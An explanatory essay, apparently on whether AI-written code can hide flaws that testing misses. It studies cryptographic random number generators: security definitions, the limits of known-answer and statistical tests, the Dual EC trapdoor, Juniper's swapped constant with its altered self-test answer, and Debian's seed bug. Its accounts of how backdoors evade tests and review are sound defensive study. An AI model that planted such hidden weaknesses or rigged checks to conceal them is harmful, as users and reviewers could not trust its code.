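# Can AI-written code carry weaknesses that no functional test or output inspection reveals?

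## What testing can and cannot show about a random number generator

A cryptographic random number generator produces the unpredictable numbers from which a computer system makes its secret keys. Web browsers, phones, banks and servers all rely on one. An outsider who can guess the numbers can work out the keys, and then the strength of the encryption no longer matters.

Engineers check most software, including random number generators, in two ways. A functional test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the output with expected results. Output inspection examines what the program produces, often with statistics, without looking at the code. A program can pass both and still have a flaw that anyone who knows about it can exploit. This matters for AI-written code because someone who did not write a program, and may not have read it, has little besides its tests and output to judge it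 by.

Random number generators are the best place to study weaknesses that tests miss. A bad generator does not make anything else malfunction. A predictable key encrypts and decrypts messages as well as an unpredictable one, so users see no sign of the weakness. Cryptographers also have an exact definition of a good generator, which makes it possible to identify what a given test misses. Finally, several publicly documented generators were weak for years while their output looked normal.

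### Keys, seeds and entropy

A key is a number that controls a cryptographic operation. A cipher is a method for scrambling data, and it scrambles the same message differently with different keys. Designers usually publish the method, so security depends on how hard the key is to guess.

Computers usually produce such numbers in two stages. A physical process, such as thermal noise in a circuit or the timing of a disk drive, supplies a short string of bits called the seed. An algorithm then computes as much output from the seed as the system needs. The algorithm is deterministic, meaning the same seed always gives the same output. *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Rukhin, Soto and colleagues, 2010) states that "all true randomness is confined to seed generation".

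Entropy measures how unpredictable the seed is. A seed with n bits of entropy is about as hard to guess as one of 2^n equally likely values. Standards use a cautious version called min-entropy. *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators* (Barker and Kelsey, 2015) defines it as −log2(max p), where max p is the probability of the most likely value, which is an attacker's best first guess. Suppose a faulty device produces an all-zero 128-bit seed half the time and a perfectly random one otherwise. Its Shannon entropy, the more familiar average measure, is about 65 bits, but its min-entropy is 1 bit. Min-entropy better reflects the risk because an attacker who guesses all zeros is right half the time.

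Entropy is a property of the process that picks the seed, not of any particular string of zeros and ones. It depends on which strings the process could have produced and how likely each one was.

Barker and Kelsey's document is the current US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard for the deterministic part of a generator. It supports security strengths of 112, 128, 192 and 256 bits, where a strength of S bits means an attacker needs roughly 2^S operations to break the generator. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) requires at least 240 bits of min-entropy when a deterministic generator starts, according to *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2026), which compares the American and German rules.

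### What "secure" means

The standard definition imagines a contest. D is any procedure that receives a string of bits and answers 1 or 0, where 1 stands for "this came from the generator". D may use the generator's algorithm and all its public constants. It lacks only the seed, and it must finish in a feasible amount of time. Mui, Tang and Walsh (2025), in *The Twisted Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator*, state the condition in its usual form. A generator is secure if, for every such D, the quantity

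|Pr[D(output) = 1] − Pr[D(random) = 1]|

is negligible. The first probability is how often D answers 1 when it receives the generator's output from a random seed. The second is how often it answers 1 on truly random bits. A D that cannot tell them apart answers 1 equally often in both cases, and the difference is zero. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any power of the seed length as seeds get longer.

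The definition also covers prediction. If someone could guess the next output bit noticeably better than chance, that method would give a good D, which would predict each bit, check the prediction, and answer 1 if more predictions were correct than luck would explain.

One simple generator, which NIST describes alongside its statistical tests, starts from a 512-bit number x and repeatedly replaces it with the last 512 bits of 2x² + 3x + 1, outputting each new number in full. If x is even the next value is odd, and if x is odd the next value is even, so the last bit of each number alternates forever. Suppose D checks the last bits of 100 successive numbers and answers 1 if they alternate. D always answers 1 on the generator's output, but does so with probability only 2^−99 on random bits. These probabilities differ by almost exactly 1, which makes the generator about as insecure as one can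 be. Yet Saarinen (2022), in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, includes it among the insecure generators that pass NIST's tests.

A single D like this one is enough to show that a generator fails the definition. No finite set of tests, however large, can show that a generator meets it, because the definition covers every feasible D and there are infinitely many. For example, a program that always prints the same long string will pass the same tests every time if that string passed them once, even though its output has no entropy.

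Evidence that a generator is good therefore has to come from something other than testing. According to Saarinen, a cryptographer at the company PQShield, it is usually a mathematical proof that anyone who could break the generator could also break a well-studied cipher or hash function inside it. (A hash function condenses data of any length into a short scrambled string.) Such a proof justifies only as much confidence in the generator as there is in that component. It also covers only the design and assumes a properly random seed, so it doesn't establish what a particular program does on a particular machine.

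### Known-answer tests

The functional test for a random number generator is the known-answer test. The tester runs the generator on inputs whose correct outputs are already known and checks whether its outputs match.

*The NIST SP 800-90 Deterministic Random Bit Generator Validation System (DRBGVS)* (Hall, 2009) describes how NIST tests random number generators in products whose makers want official validation. Each test case consists of 15 trials. A trial supplies every input, including the bits that stand in for fresh entropy, and leaves a blank for the answer. The vendor's code starts the generator, produces one block of output and discards it, then produces a second block and returns it as the answer. NIST's public web page *CAVP Testing* (2016) offers similar files of inputs and answers for informal checks.

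This testing works well for ordinary programming mistakes. Cryptographic functions spread any small change over the whole output, so a slip in the code tends to produce completely wrong bits, and a few trials are enough to expose it. A mistake that affects only rare inputs can go undetected. Hall acknowledged that the trials sample a small number of the possible cases, and that passing them does not imply full conformance with the standard.

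Known-answer tests have a more basic limit. The tester has to supply the seed material to know what output to expect, so the test never exercises the part of the system that gathers seed material in normal use. Barker and Kelsey note that the test inputs may be public, and forbid their use in normal operation. A product with a correct algorithm can therefore pass every trial and still start from something as guessable as the date and time when a customer uses it.

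Known-answer tests also cannot detect flaws in the design. The expected answers come from the standard, so a faithful implementation of a flawed standard will pass. In 2009 Hall's procedure covered four designs, including Dual EC, which NIST dropped in 2014 after years of suspicion that it contained a backdoor.

### Statistical test suites

Statistical tests examine only a generator's output, and their history helps explain why. Saarinen traces them to four tests of randomness that Kendall and Babington Smith proposed in the late 1930s, when the users of random numbers were statisticians and scientists. A simulation can use a sequence that everyone knows in advance, as long as it has no misleading patterns, because no adversary is trying to guess it.

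The best-known suite today is NIST SP 800-22, by Rukhin and colleagues, which has 15 tests. Each test yields a P-value, the probability that a perfect generator would produce a sequence that looks less random by that measure. The sequence fails if the P-value is below a chosen level α, often 0.01. The simplest test counts ones and zeros. A million bits from a perfect generator contain 500,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 500, so at α = 0.01 a million-bit sequence passes if it has between roughly 498,700 and 501,300 ones. The sequence 010101… passes because exactly half its bits are ones, so other tests examine runs of equal bits, repeated patterns, periodic signals and other features.

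The 1% is how often a good generator fails by chance. How often a bad generator passes is a separate number, β. Rukhin and colleagues explain that β has no fixed value, because data can be non-random in infinitely many ways and each way has its own β. Yet a few paragraphs later they write that a sequence with a P-value above 0.01 counts as random "with a confidence of 99%". A pass does not justify that figure unless β is known for the particular defect one fears.

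The document's abstract warns that "statistical testing cannot serve as a substitute for cryptanalysis", the expert search for ways to break a design, and its introduction adds that no finite set of tests is complete. In April 2022, NIST decided to revise the suite and, in particular, to reject its use for assessing cryptographic random number generators (NIST, 2022). The 2010 edition by Rukhin and colleagues was still current in May 2026, with a note that NIST will revise it, and the news list on NIST's *Random Bit Generation* page, last updated in December 2025, shows no draft. Riesinger and Fuß (2025) found imprecise constants, wrong worked examples and bugs in the suite and its software.

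The suite can even rate a bad generator above a good one. Saarinen notes that good physical sources of entropy generally have some bias and would fail it, while the output of any standard cipher or hash function passes even without a secret seed. Evaluators therefore now want the raw, unprocessed signal and an account of the physics that produces it. Barker and colleagues treat black-box statistical tests, which examine only the generator's output, as a "sanity check" on that account. Discussing the German rules, they add that such tests can falsify a claim about entropy but never verify one.

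Researchers still disagree on how much a pass shows. *Random Number Generation from Pulsars* (2025) reports a clean pass for a generator that draws on signals from a rotating star, but treats it only as a complement to a theoretical argument, because weak generators pass too. That caution is right, especially since the bits went through two standard hash functions before the tests and would very probably have passed regardless of the star's signal. *Refracted Light Interaction in Turbulent Bubbling Water (RLITBW)* (2026) follows the older practice of treating a pass as "strong evidence" of the generator's quality, after ten sequences of a million bits passed all the applicable tests. That result is evidence that the bits have no gross pattern, but it doesn't show how hard they are to guess.

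### A sound cipher with a 15-bit seed

A random number generator can be built from a cipher that nobody knows how to break. The generator uses the seed as the cipher's key, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and outputs the results in order. With a random 128-bit seed, this is a respectable generator. But if a fault in the seeding lets only 15 of the 128 bits vary, the generator can produce only 2^15 = 32,768 different streams.

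Each of those streams comes from a sound cipher with an ordinary key, so each looks random. About 328 of the 32,768 would fail any given test at the 1% level, the same number as if the streams were truly random. A known-answer test also misses the weakness, because it supplies its own seed and the cipher handles that seed correctly.

This generator still fails the definition of security completely. Suppose D computes all 32,768 streams and answers 1 if the string it is given is among them. D is always right on the generator's output, and it answers 1 on a random million-bit string with probability 2^15/2^1,000,000, which is effectively zero. D is also fast, since an ordinary laptop can run through 32,768 seeds in well under a second. With a full 128-bit seed, the same search would take about 3 × 10^38 trials, which is not feasible under the definition.

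A fast and decisive test therefore exists, but it is not among the suite's 15. It depends on knowing how this generator gets its seed, and the suite examines only the output stream. One stream does not reveal how many others the generator could have produced, just as one card from a face-down deck does not reveal whether the other 51 are all different.

Testing more streams would not necessarily reveal the fault. Rukhin and colleagues call it inadequate to test a generator on the output of a single seed, but their suite tests each sequence separately, then checks how many passed and how the P-values are distributed. It does not check whether any two sequences are identical. A tester who did check would still need a fair number of streams. If the generator restarts ten times with fresh seeds from its own faulty source, the chance that any two streams are identical is about 1 in 730. An even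 chance of a repeat takes about 214 restarts, compared with around 2 × 10^19 for a proper 128-bit seed.

This is still output inspection, but it examines many outputs together and can catch faults that no examination of a single stream would. The example resembles a real case. From 2006 to 2008, an editing error left Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, with about this many possible starting points.

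### Three meanings of "undetectable"

Someone who sees only a single stream of output cannot detect the 15-bit weakness, but it may be quite plain in the code. The reader has to find the lines that collect the seed and work out how many values it can take.

Someone reading the code may miss a weakness because the program is very long, because the error lies in how two distant parts interact, or because the code correctly follows a flawed specification. Such a weakness is undetectable only relative to the reader's skill, time and tools, so a better reader may later find it.

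A stronger meaning comes from mathematics. A trapdoor is a secret number that makes a hard computation easy for its holder but not for anyone else. In the classic example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering them from their product takes effort that rises steeply with the product's length. (Saarinen needed about 95 minutes on a 64-thread server to factor a 429-bit number; designers who rely on this difficulty choose much longer ones.) Some generators use such a product as a fixed constant. The code contains only the product, but whoever chose the primes may be able to work out the generator's secret state from its output. Saarinen cites a generator of this type in a 2011 international standard, which prints the products but not their factors.

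A backdoor is a weakness that somebody placed on purpose so that a person who knows of it can get in. A deliberately shortened seed would be a backdoor that anybody who notices it can use, whereas a trapdoor keeps out everyone who lacks its key. Mui and colleagues define a generator as backdoored if its public constants can come with a key that lets some feasible D tell output from randomness almost without fail. A generator can meet this definition and still be secure in the ordinary sense, which concerns every D without the key. Collecting more output or inventing cleverer statistics then doesn't help an outsider, unless the outsider can solve the hard problem on which the trapdoor rests.

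Reviewers can often see where a secret number would fit in a generator's design, even though they can't tell whether anybody holds it. Pseudorandom generation doesn't need the kind of mathematics that allows trapdoors, and Saarinen advises reviewers to treat such mathematics as a warning sign where an ordinary cipher would have done the job. Cryptographers came to suspect Dual EC by reading its design, without ever seeing a key.

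### Accident and intent

Tests cannot show whether a weakness was deliberate. If one programmer limits the seed to 15 bits by mistake and another does it as sabotage, the two programs can be identical, and then every test gives the same result for both. The formal definition of a backdoored generator does not depend on motive either. It requires that a key could exist, and a generator can meet it even if the person who chose the constants threw the key away or never computed it.

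Passing a set of tests is better evidence against accidental errors than against sabotage. Accidental errors arise without regard to the tests, so a reasonable set of tests catches many of them. A saboteur can know the tests beforehand, because standards bodies publish them. Hall wrote that the tests in NIST's programme help to find accidental errors but are not meant to detect "intentional attempts to misrepresent conformance". A validated generator is probably free of the more common accidental errors, but validation gives almost no assurance that nobody weakened it deliberately. To establish that somebody did, investigators need evidence from outside the program, such as who chose a constant and who approved a change.

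## 2004–2015: Dual EC, a standard with a possible secret key, and Juniper's altered copy

In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described how the maker of a cryptographic device could steal its owner's secrets, a subject they called kleptography. The device would appear to follow its public specification, but the numbers it produced would leak the secrets to the maker. A trapdoor would stop anyone else from using the leak, even someone who took the device apart and understood the attack. *Cliptography* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2015), which Yung co-wrote, points out that such attacks can work even if the device's output is indistinguishable from that of a secure reference version.

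Young and Yung were thinking of sealed chips and programs that users have to trust without seeing how they work, but the best-known suspected case is an algorithm that the US government published in full.

### Two points and the number that links them

Dual EC (Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator) came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence for the United States and protects the government's own communications.

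In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a finite set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ − 3x + b, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime number. A simple rule adds any two points to give a third. Adding s copies of a point Q gives the point sQ. A computer can find sQ quickly even if s is 256 bits long, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover s from Q and sQ. Much everyday encryption depends on that difficulty.

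The Dual EC standard fixes a curve and two points on it, P and Q. The generator's internal state is a secret 256-bit number s. In outline, the generator computes sQ, drops the first 16 bits of its x-coordinate and outputs the other 240. The x-coordinate of sP then becomes the next state.

Because the number of points on the curve is prime, some number d must satisfy P = dQ. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, a history of the standard, explain what d makes possible. Its holder can multiply an output point by d and get

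d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

which gives away the next state and therefore all later output. The 16 missing bits are a small obstacle, since they leave at most 65,536 possibilities to try.

As an example with ordinary numbers, let Q be 7 and P be 35, so that d is 5. If s is 10, the output is 70 and the next state is 350. Someone who knows d can get the next state by multiplying the output by 5. Anyone can find d here by dividing 35 by 7, but nobody knows a feasible way to do the equivalent division on the curve, so only someone who already has d can use this shortcut.

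Whoever chooses the two points, P and Q, can easily know d by picking it first and computing one point from the other. A designer can rule this out by deriving Q from the hash of a published text, because then nobody could have picked d beforehand. NIST's standard printed P and Q without saying where they came from, an omission also found in other standards.

The trapdoor has no effect on how the generator runs, so known-answer tests cannot reveal it.

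### Doubts before the standard, 2004–2006

Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented Dual EC publicly at a NIST workshop in July 2004. He argued that it offered "increased assurance" because its security would rest on a single well-studied problem, the difficulty of finding s from Q and sQ. This assurance was supposed to make up for its slowness. Even with every known optimisation, Dual EC is about a hundred times slower than the other generators in the standard.

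In October 2004 John Kelsey, the NIST cryptographer who co-wrote the standard, asked Johnson where Q came from. Johnson replied by e-mail that Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key", which is the number that links the two points. Johnson added that Q could also be generated in a way that avoided this, but the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and Johnson was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The exchange became public in 2014, when Kelsey wrote, "I didn't catch why this was significant then".

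Kelsey's drafting notes help explain that. Kelsey wrote "here's the limit of my competence" next to the passage on generators of this type in an internal draft, and asked for someone with the right mathematics, possibly from the NSA, to review it. The NSA, which had supplied the algorithm, was thus also a source of expert advice on it.

Others worked out the trapdoor independently. By January 2005, Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, had described it in a patent application, along with ways to use and prevent it. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft raised the problem in 2005 with the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) committee that was preparing a parallel standard. By Kelsey's account, the NSA answered that it had "generated (P,Q) in a secure, classified way", wanted existing devices with these points to be able to get government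 certification, and thought it reasonable to let other users generate their own.

The first objections NIST received from outside academics concerned a different flaw. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a cryptographer in Norway, sent NIST a paper showing that Dual EC's output was more biased than its proponents had acknowledged. Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko in Eindhoven strengthened the result in May. Their method takes a 240-bit block of output and counts the points on the curve whose x-coordinate ends in those bits. The count averages 65,536 for random blocks and one more for Dual EC blocks, because the point that produced the block is always counted. Mui and colleagues report that Schoenmakers and Sidorenko could tell Dual EC from random bits with 54.9% accuracy after 2.5 hours on a PC, compared with 50% for guessing.

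That is enough to fail the standard definition of a secure generator, even against people who don't have d. The flaw also shows in the output, but the people who devised the test that found it had read the design and knew which curve to use. The count has a standard deviation of 256, and Mui and colleagues estimate that the test needs about a million blocks to separate the two averages reliably. A million-bit sequence, a common length for the NIST test suite, contains about 4,200 blocks.

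The obvious repair was to drop more bits from each block. According to Bernstein and colleagues, this would also have closed the trapdoor, since each extra bit dropped doubles the number of possibilities the holder of d has to try. NIST kept the 16-bit cut and published the standard in June 2006. Gjøsteen's paper had arrived after the comment deadline, but NIST had acted on at least two other late comments.

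The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had already adopted Dual EC in 2005. In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved a draft that did not include the algorithm. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement, which contained Dual EC with the same P and Q.

### Why the 2007 warning did not remove it

Ferguson and Dan Shumow, also of Microsoft, made the trapdoor widely known in a short talk at the Crypto conference in August 2007. They showed that whoever had generated the points could predict the generator's output, and stated on a slide that they were not accusing NIST of including the trapdoor on purpose. In November the security writer Bruce Schneier advised readers of *Wired* not to use Dual EC under any circumstances.

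NIST replied to Schneier in a letter that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, so it was not withdrawing the algorithm. Critics could hardly have produced such evidence. Keeping d leaves no trace in P or Q, and to demonstrate the trapdoor with the official points, an outsider would first have to solve the hard problem that the security of elliptic-curve cryptography depends on. The critics argued that users should not have to trust whoever chose the points, particularly when the standard contained three other generators that were faster and raised no such concern.

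NIST could also point out that the standard let users generate their own points, and that an appendix explained how. But the standard advised against doing so, and a separate rule required products seeking government certification to use the official points. Certification was a main reason for a company to implement a NIST generator at all, so the rule undid much of what the appendix offered. *The basic back door*, a web page on the mathematics of Dual EC, quotes Kelsey on whether users had generated their own points: "As far as we know, nobody actually did this."

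Cryptographers stopped paying attention to Dual EC. Bernstein and colleagues write that by the end of 2007 the public research community regarded it as dead. Leaving it in the standard may have seemed harmless, since few people would knowingly choose a slow, biased generator with a suspected backdoor, but dozens of commercial software libraries on NIST's list of validated products included it. *Exploitability in TLS* puts the number of certified implementations in the hundreds. Many offered Dual EC only as an option, but it was the default in BSAFE, a library of cryptographic code that RSA Security sold to other software companies.

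### Leaked documents and a reported payment

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and *ProPublica* reported on secret NSA documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor. The documents described a programme to influence the design of commercial products so that the agency could read the traffic they protected. Its budget was about $250 million a year. According to the *Times*, internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness "discovered by two Microsoft cryptographers in 2007". The agency had written the standard and pushed it on the international standards body, an effort it privately called "a challenge in finesse". The article did not name Dual EC, but its description leaves little doubt that it meant this algorithm.

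In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE. Two months later, Art Coviello, RSA's executive chairman, responded at the company's conference that the market for RSA's encryption tools had shrunk largely to the federal government and its suppliers, and that having the algorithm as a default let the company meet certification requirements. That is a weaker reason to make Dual EC the default than to include it, because the other generators in the standard could be certified too.

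The fullest account from the NSA's side came from Richard George, who was technical director of its defensive branch until 2011. In a talk in May 2014, George said that the agency had wanted Dual EC for its own use and had expected nobody else to adopt something so ugly and slow. He said other users were free to choose their own parameters. Bernstein and colleagues reply that the certification rule in practice prevented users from doing so. They also knew of no public comment from the NSA on the payment to RSA, or on the instruction to Johnson not to discuss another way of generating Q.

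Bernstein and colleagues write that the available documents "strongly suggest" a deliberate and coordinated attack on the standards process. A web summary by seven of their co-authors on a related study is more cautious, describing the 2013 reports as apparent evidence for the possibility of a deliberate design. Nobody has published d, so there is no direct proof that the NSA has it. Even so, a deliberate backdoor is the most likely explanation, because the memos, the 2004 e-mail and the refusal to consider a safer Q fit together well, and George's account explains only part of them.

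NIST's own account focuses on public trust. NIST (2014) said that after news reports raised concern about whether Dual EC could be trusted, it immediately recommended against using the algorithm and reopened the standard for comment. It removed Dual EC from the draft in April 2014, more than six months after the leaks (Nextgov, *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards*, 2014), and issued the final revision in June 2015. In a bulletin on that revision, Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) again cited public concern about security as the reason. NIST also began a review of how it develops cryptographic standards.

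### Which products were exposed

To read encrypted traffic, someone who knows d must also see enough of the generator's raw output, and a product may reveal very little of it. George made this point in the 2014 talk and said that no critic had managed to generate their own parameters and carry out the attack in real life.

Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues had done so the month before. In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014), they studied four software libraries that set up TLS connections, which protect web pages and e-mail. When a TLS connection starts, the server sends some random bytes unencrypted and uses others to make secret keys. An eavesdropper who can work out the second set from the first can decrypt the connection. The researchers did not know d for the official points, so they replaced the constants in each library with a pair for which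 they did know it. They then recorded connections and tried to recover the keys.

They succeeded with all four, but had to repair one first. The times below are the longest an attack took on a 16-processor cluster.

| Library | Dual EC the default? | Time to break one connection |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C and C++ | Yes | About 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | Yes | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | No | 63 minutes to 3 hours, depending on what traffic the attacker has |
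| OpenSSL, after repair | No | About 1 second to 83 minutes, or much longer if the attacker cannot guess certain details of the server |

The electricity for most of these attacks would cost between a thousandth of a cent and one dollar per connection. The large differences in time come from ordinary programming decisions. For example, BSAFE for C saved unused random bytes for later, which happened to put a longer unbroken stretch of output on the network. OpenSSL mixed the time and other values into each request, which gave an attacker more to guess. Checkoway and colleagues conclude in their web summary that a motivated attacker with d could decrypt chosen targets in every case, and that mass decryption is probably possible with BSAFE for C.

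OpenSSL needed repair because Dual EC did not work in its certified version. An error in a self-test shut the generator down as soon as it started. The module had still passed its official validation, and nobody had reported the error. The known-answer tests missed it because they ran in a special test mode in which it did not occur. Microsoft's version computed the final step that a 2007 revision of the standard had added, but mistakenly ignored the result.

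That revision has also attracted suspicion. In March 2007 NIST added an extra state update after each request, officially to protect earlier output if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the change also restored the trapdoor in many cases where a program mixes extra input into each request, and that a simpler change would have given the same protection without restoring it. The revision made little difference to the products Checkoway and colleagues studied, because none of their attacks depended on it.

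The researchers also found that BSAFE for Java contained code for Extended Random, an optional feature that makes each side of a TLS connection send more random bytes. An NSA employee co-wrote the 2008 proposal for it. The stated reason was that the existing random values were too short, but Bernstein and colleagues found no technical merit in this. With the feature on, using the trapdoor would take up to 65,000 times less work. The feature was off in the version the researchers examined, and they had no evidence that RSA ever shipped a version with it on.

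The number of exposed servers is unclear. An internet-wide scan got usable replies from 21.8 million servers, of which 720 showed a distinctive mark of BSAFE for Java. BSAFE for C leaves no such mark by default, so 720 is a minimum for servers running either version. Another 2.7 million appeared to run Microsoft's library, but Windows does not turn on Dual EC by default, and the scan could not show which owners had turned it on.

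### Juniper's altered copy

On 17 December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that an internal code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. Companies and government agencies used these devices to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted links between offices or to remote staff. Juniper said the code could let a knowledgeable attacker decrypt VPN connections and could also let an attacker log in as administrator. It released corrected versions of ScreenOS and gave few other details.

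Outside researchers worked out much of the rest from the firmware, the software Juniper had distributed for the devices. They compared the corrected releases with the earlier ones to see what Juniper had removed. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a study by one team, traces the problem through dozens of ScreenOS releases over nearly a decade. Juniper did not publish its source code, so the team had to reconstruct the program's logic from the machine code.

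The decryption flaw came from a tiny change. ScreenOS used Dual EC with Juniper's own Q instead of the official one. At some point before releases in August and September 2012, somebody replaced Juniper's Q with another. They also replaced the expected response in the known-answer test that checked Dual EC on the device, so the test continued to pass. Whoever made the change presumably knew the d that went with the new Q and could read VPN traffic from affected devices for the next three years.

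ScreenOS had a safeguard that should have prevented this, but it never ran. The safeguard was a second generator, X9.31, which was meant to process Dual EC's output before ScreenOS used it. X9.31 relies on an ordinary cipher, so its output would have hidden the raw Dual EC numbers that the holder of d needs to see. After the 2013 leaks, Juniper published an article to reassure its customers, which stated that ScreenOS used X9.31 in this way and that it used its own points. Both statements were wrong, because by 2013 the devices were shipping with the intruder's point and skipping X9.31.

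X9.31 never ran because of a programming error. A loop was supposed to call it repeatedly until a counter of finished bytes reached 32. Just before the loop, ScreenOS called another routine to give X9.31 a fresh seed from Dual EC. That routine used the same counter and left it at 32, so the loop ended before its first pass. The routine had also put its Dual EC output in the memory meant to hold the finished random numbers, so the rest of the system used those 32 random-looking bytes.

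*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* reports that several experienced researchers knew the routine probably contained a bug but missed it until their colleague Willem Pinckaers noticed the shared counter. The laboratory that evaluated ScreenOS for government certification also missed it and certified the product as using X9.31. The paper suggests that a tool that records which parts of a program actually run might have caught the mistake. A known-answer test of the whole chain might also have caught it, in principle, if someone had calculated the expected result independently. Neither method would have flagged the altered Q if whoever altered it also controlled the expected answers.

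The safeguard had been useless since October 2008, when Juniper released ScreenOS 6.2. That release introduced Dual EC and made several other changes that would help an attacker. One lengthened the random value that a device sends in the clear at the start of a VPN connection from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes to recover the state of Dual EC, so the older length would have prevented the attack. As far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes. They may have had innocent reasons, but the changes let anyone who knew the d for Juniper's original Q decrypt at least some VPN traffic. Juniper did not explain how it had generated that Q, so nobody outside the company can say whether anyone knew that d.

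The team confirmed its analysis by buying a device and installing firmware with a Q for which they knew d. They set up three VPN connections with different settings and could decrypt each one from its own recorded traffic. Juniper's first fix had only restored the original Q, and the company agreed to remove Dual EC after press coverage of the researchers' results.

ScreenOS already used Dual EC, so the intruder did not need to design a backdoor. Replacing one constant changed who might hold the secret key. According to the study, the altered versions appear to have produced output that was cryptographically indistinguishable from that of earlier versions. By contrast, outsiders could observe the 2008 Debian flaw in the keys that affected machines produced.

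### Backdoored generators and public-key encryption

Dual EC has a bias that a determined analyst can find, which raises the question of whether a better designer could have avoided it. *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators*, published in 2015 by Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues, proves that backdoored generators whose output looks random to everyone without the trapdoor exist if and only if there is public-key encryption whose encrypted messages look like random bits. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it.

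Cryptographers have encryption schemes of this kind, including some that use elliptic curves. Their security is unproven, as with nearly all practical cryptography, but most experts trust it. If they are right, a generator can have a trapdoor and no detectable bias. A statistical test that reliably exposed every such generator would also break the encryption. This limits output inspection much more seriously than the gaps in any particular test suite do, and it holds even if the tester has the code and all the public constants.

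The theorem also works in the other direction, which is more encouraging for design reviewers. Any backdoored generator yields a form of public-key encryption, so a saboteur must use mathematics strong enough to provide such encryption. Dodis and colleagues suggest this is why nobody has reported a backdoored generator in real use built only from ordinary ciphers and hash functions. It also gives a theoretical basis for Saarinen's advice to be suspicious of public-key mathematics in a generator. The theorem does not cover cruder sabotage, such as a shortened seed.

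A user who has to work with a suspect generator might try to neutralise it by hashing its output. Dodis and colleagues proved that this can fail if the saboteur knew in advance which hash function the user would apply. Under their assumptions, it works if the hash also takes in a random value that was unknown when the saboteur designed the generator. In *Backdoors in Pseudorandom Number Generators*, Degabriele, Paterson and colleagues (2016) showed that backdoors can be more powerful than those considered in the 2015 paper.

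Researchers found the trapdoor in Dual EC by reading its design, but the best evidence on whether the NSA had kept the key came from leaked memos and old e-mails. Juniper found the altered constant in a code review. By comparing firmware versions, outsiders worked out when it had been changed and found the older error that had made it dangerous. Statistical tests of Dual EC's output revealed its bias, but no output test revealed the trapdoor, the changed constant or that one generator never ran.

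## 2006–2012: Debian's missing entropy and the first scans of millions of keys

Dual EC's trapdoor can't be detected from the keys that a product makes with it, but a generator with too few possible seeds can be, because it eventually gives two users the same key. Around 2010 researchers began comparing users' keys across the whole internet to find such repeats, and these scans exposed faulty products from dozens of manufacturers. The best-known generator with too few seeds came from an accident at Debian.

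### The 2006 edit

Debian's volunteers adapt thousands of free programs to run together on Linux, including OpenSSL, the library that most web servers used for encryption in 2006. In September of that year, Debian changed its copy to silence a warning from Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors. Valgrind flags places where a program reads memory before writing to it, which is usually a mistake. OpenSSL's random number generator did this harmlessly, mixing whatever was already in memory with its other inputs.

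Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) explain in *When Private Keys are Public* that the edit removed far more than the reads that had caused the warning. OpenSSL computes random numbers from a pool of data, which programs seed by passing in blocks of bytes. After the edit, OpenSSL mixed in the length of each block but not its contents. If a program supplied 32 unpredictable bytes from the operating system, only the number 32 would affect the pool.

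The pool started as all zeros. The main thing that still varied was the process ID, a number that Linux assigns to each running program. OpenSSL included it so that two copies of a program would not produce the same output, and nobody had meant it to be secret. It had 32,768 possible values, or 15 bits. The key also depended on the type of processor and on how the program handled a saved file of random data, with three possibilities for each, so there were 9 × 32,768 = 294,912 possible keys of any given length. The contents of that file, which existed only to supply randomness, had no effect.

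All of these keys worked for encrypting data and logging in, because OpenSSL still picked prime numbers of the right size, checked them and multiplied them correctly. Keys made on one machine also normally differed from each other, because Linux assigns process IDs in sequence. Someone who made a thousand keys in a row on one computer would have seen no repeats.

A simple functional test could have caught the error by starting the generator twice under the same process ID, with different seeds of equal length, and checking that the outputs differed. In Debian's version they would have been identical. But a programmer who is only trying to remove a memory warning has little reason to test whether the seed matters.

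Luciano Bello noticed the problem in May 2008, and Debian announced it on 13 May, about 20 months after the altered code became public. The blog post *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is by a user who came across the flaw nearly a year before Bello but did not report it.

### Replacing the weak keys

Once people understood the cause, they could list every weak key in advance and check their own keys against the list. On 16 May 2008, US-CERT's alert *TA08 137A* directed administrators to a program that did this for SSH, the standard system for logging in to remote computers.

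Installing the corrected OpenSSL did not repair keys that the faulty version had already made. Owners had to generate new ones, and most websites also needed a new certificate, a file signed by a certificate authority to confirm that a public key belongs to a particular site. Debian's instructions covered SSH, the web, mail servers, VPNs and the Tor anonymity network. A server that had never run Debian could also have a weak key if its owner had made the key on a machine with the faulty version.

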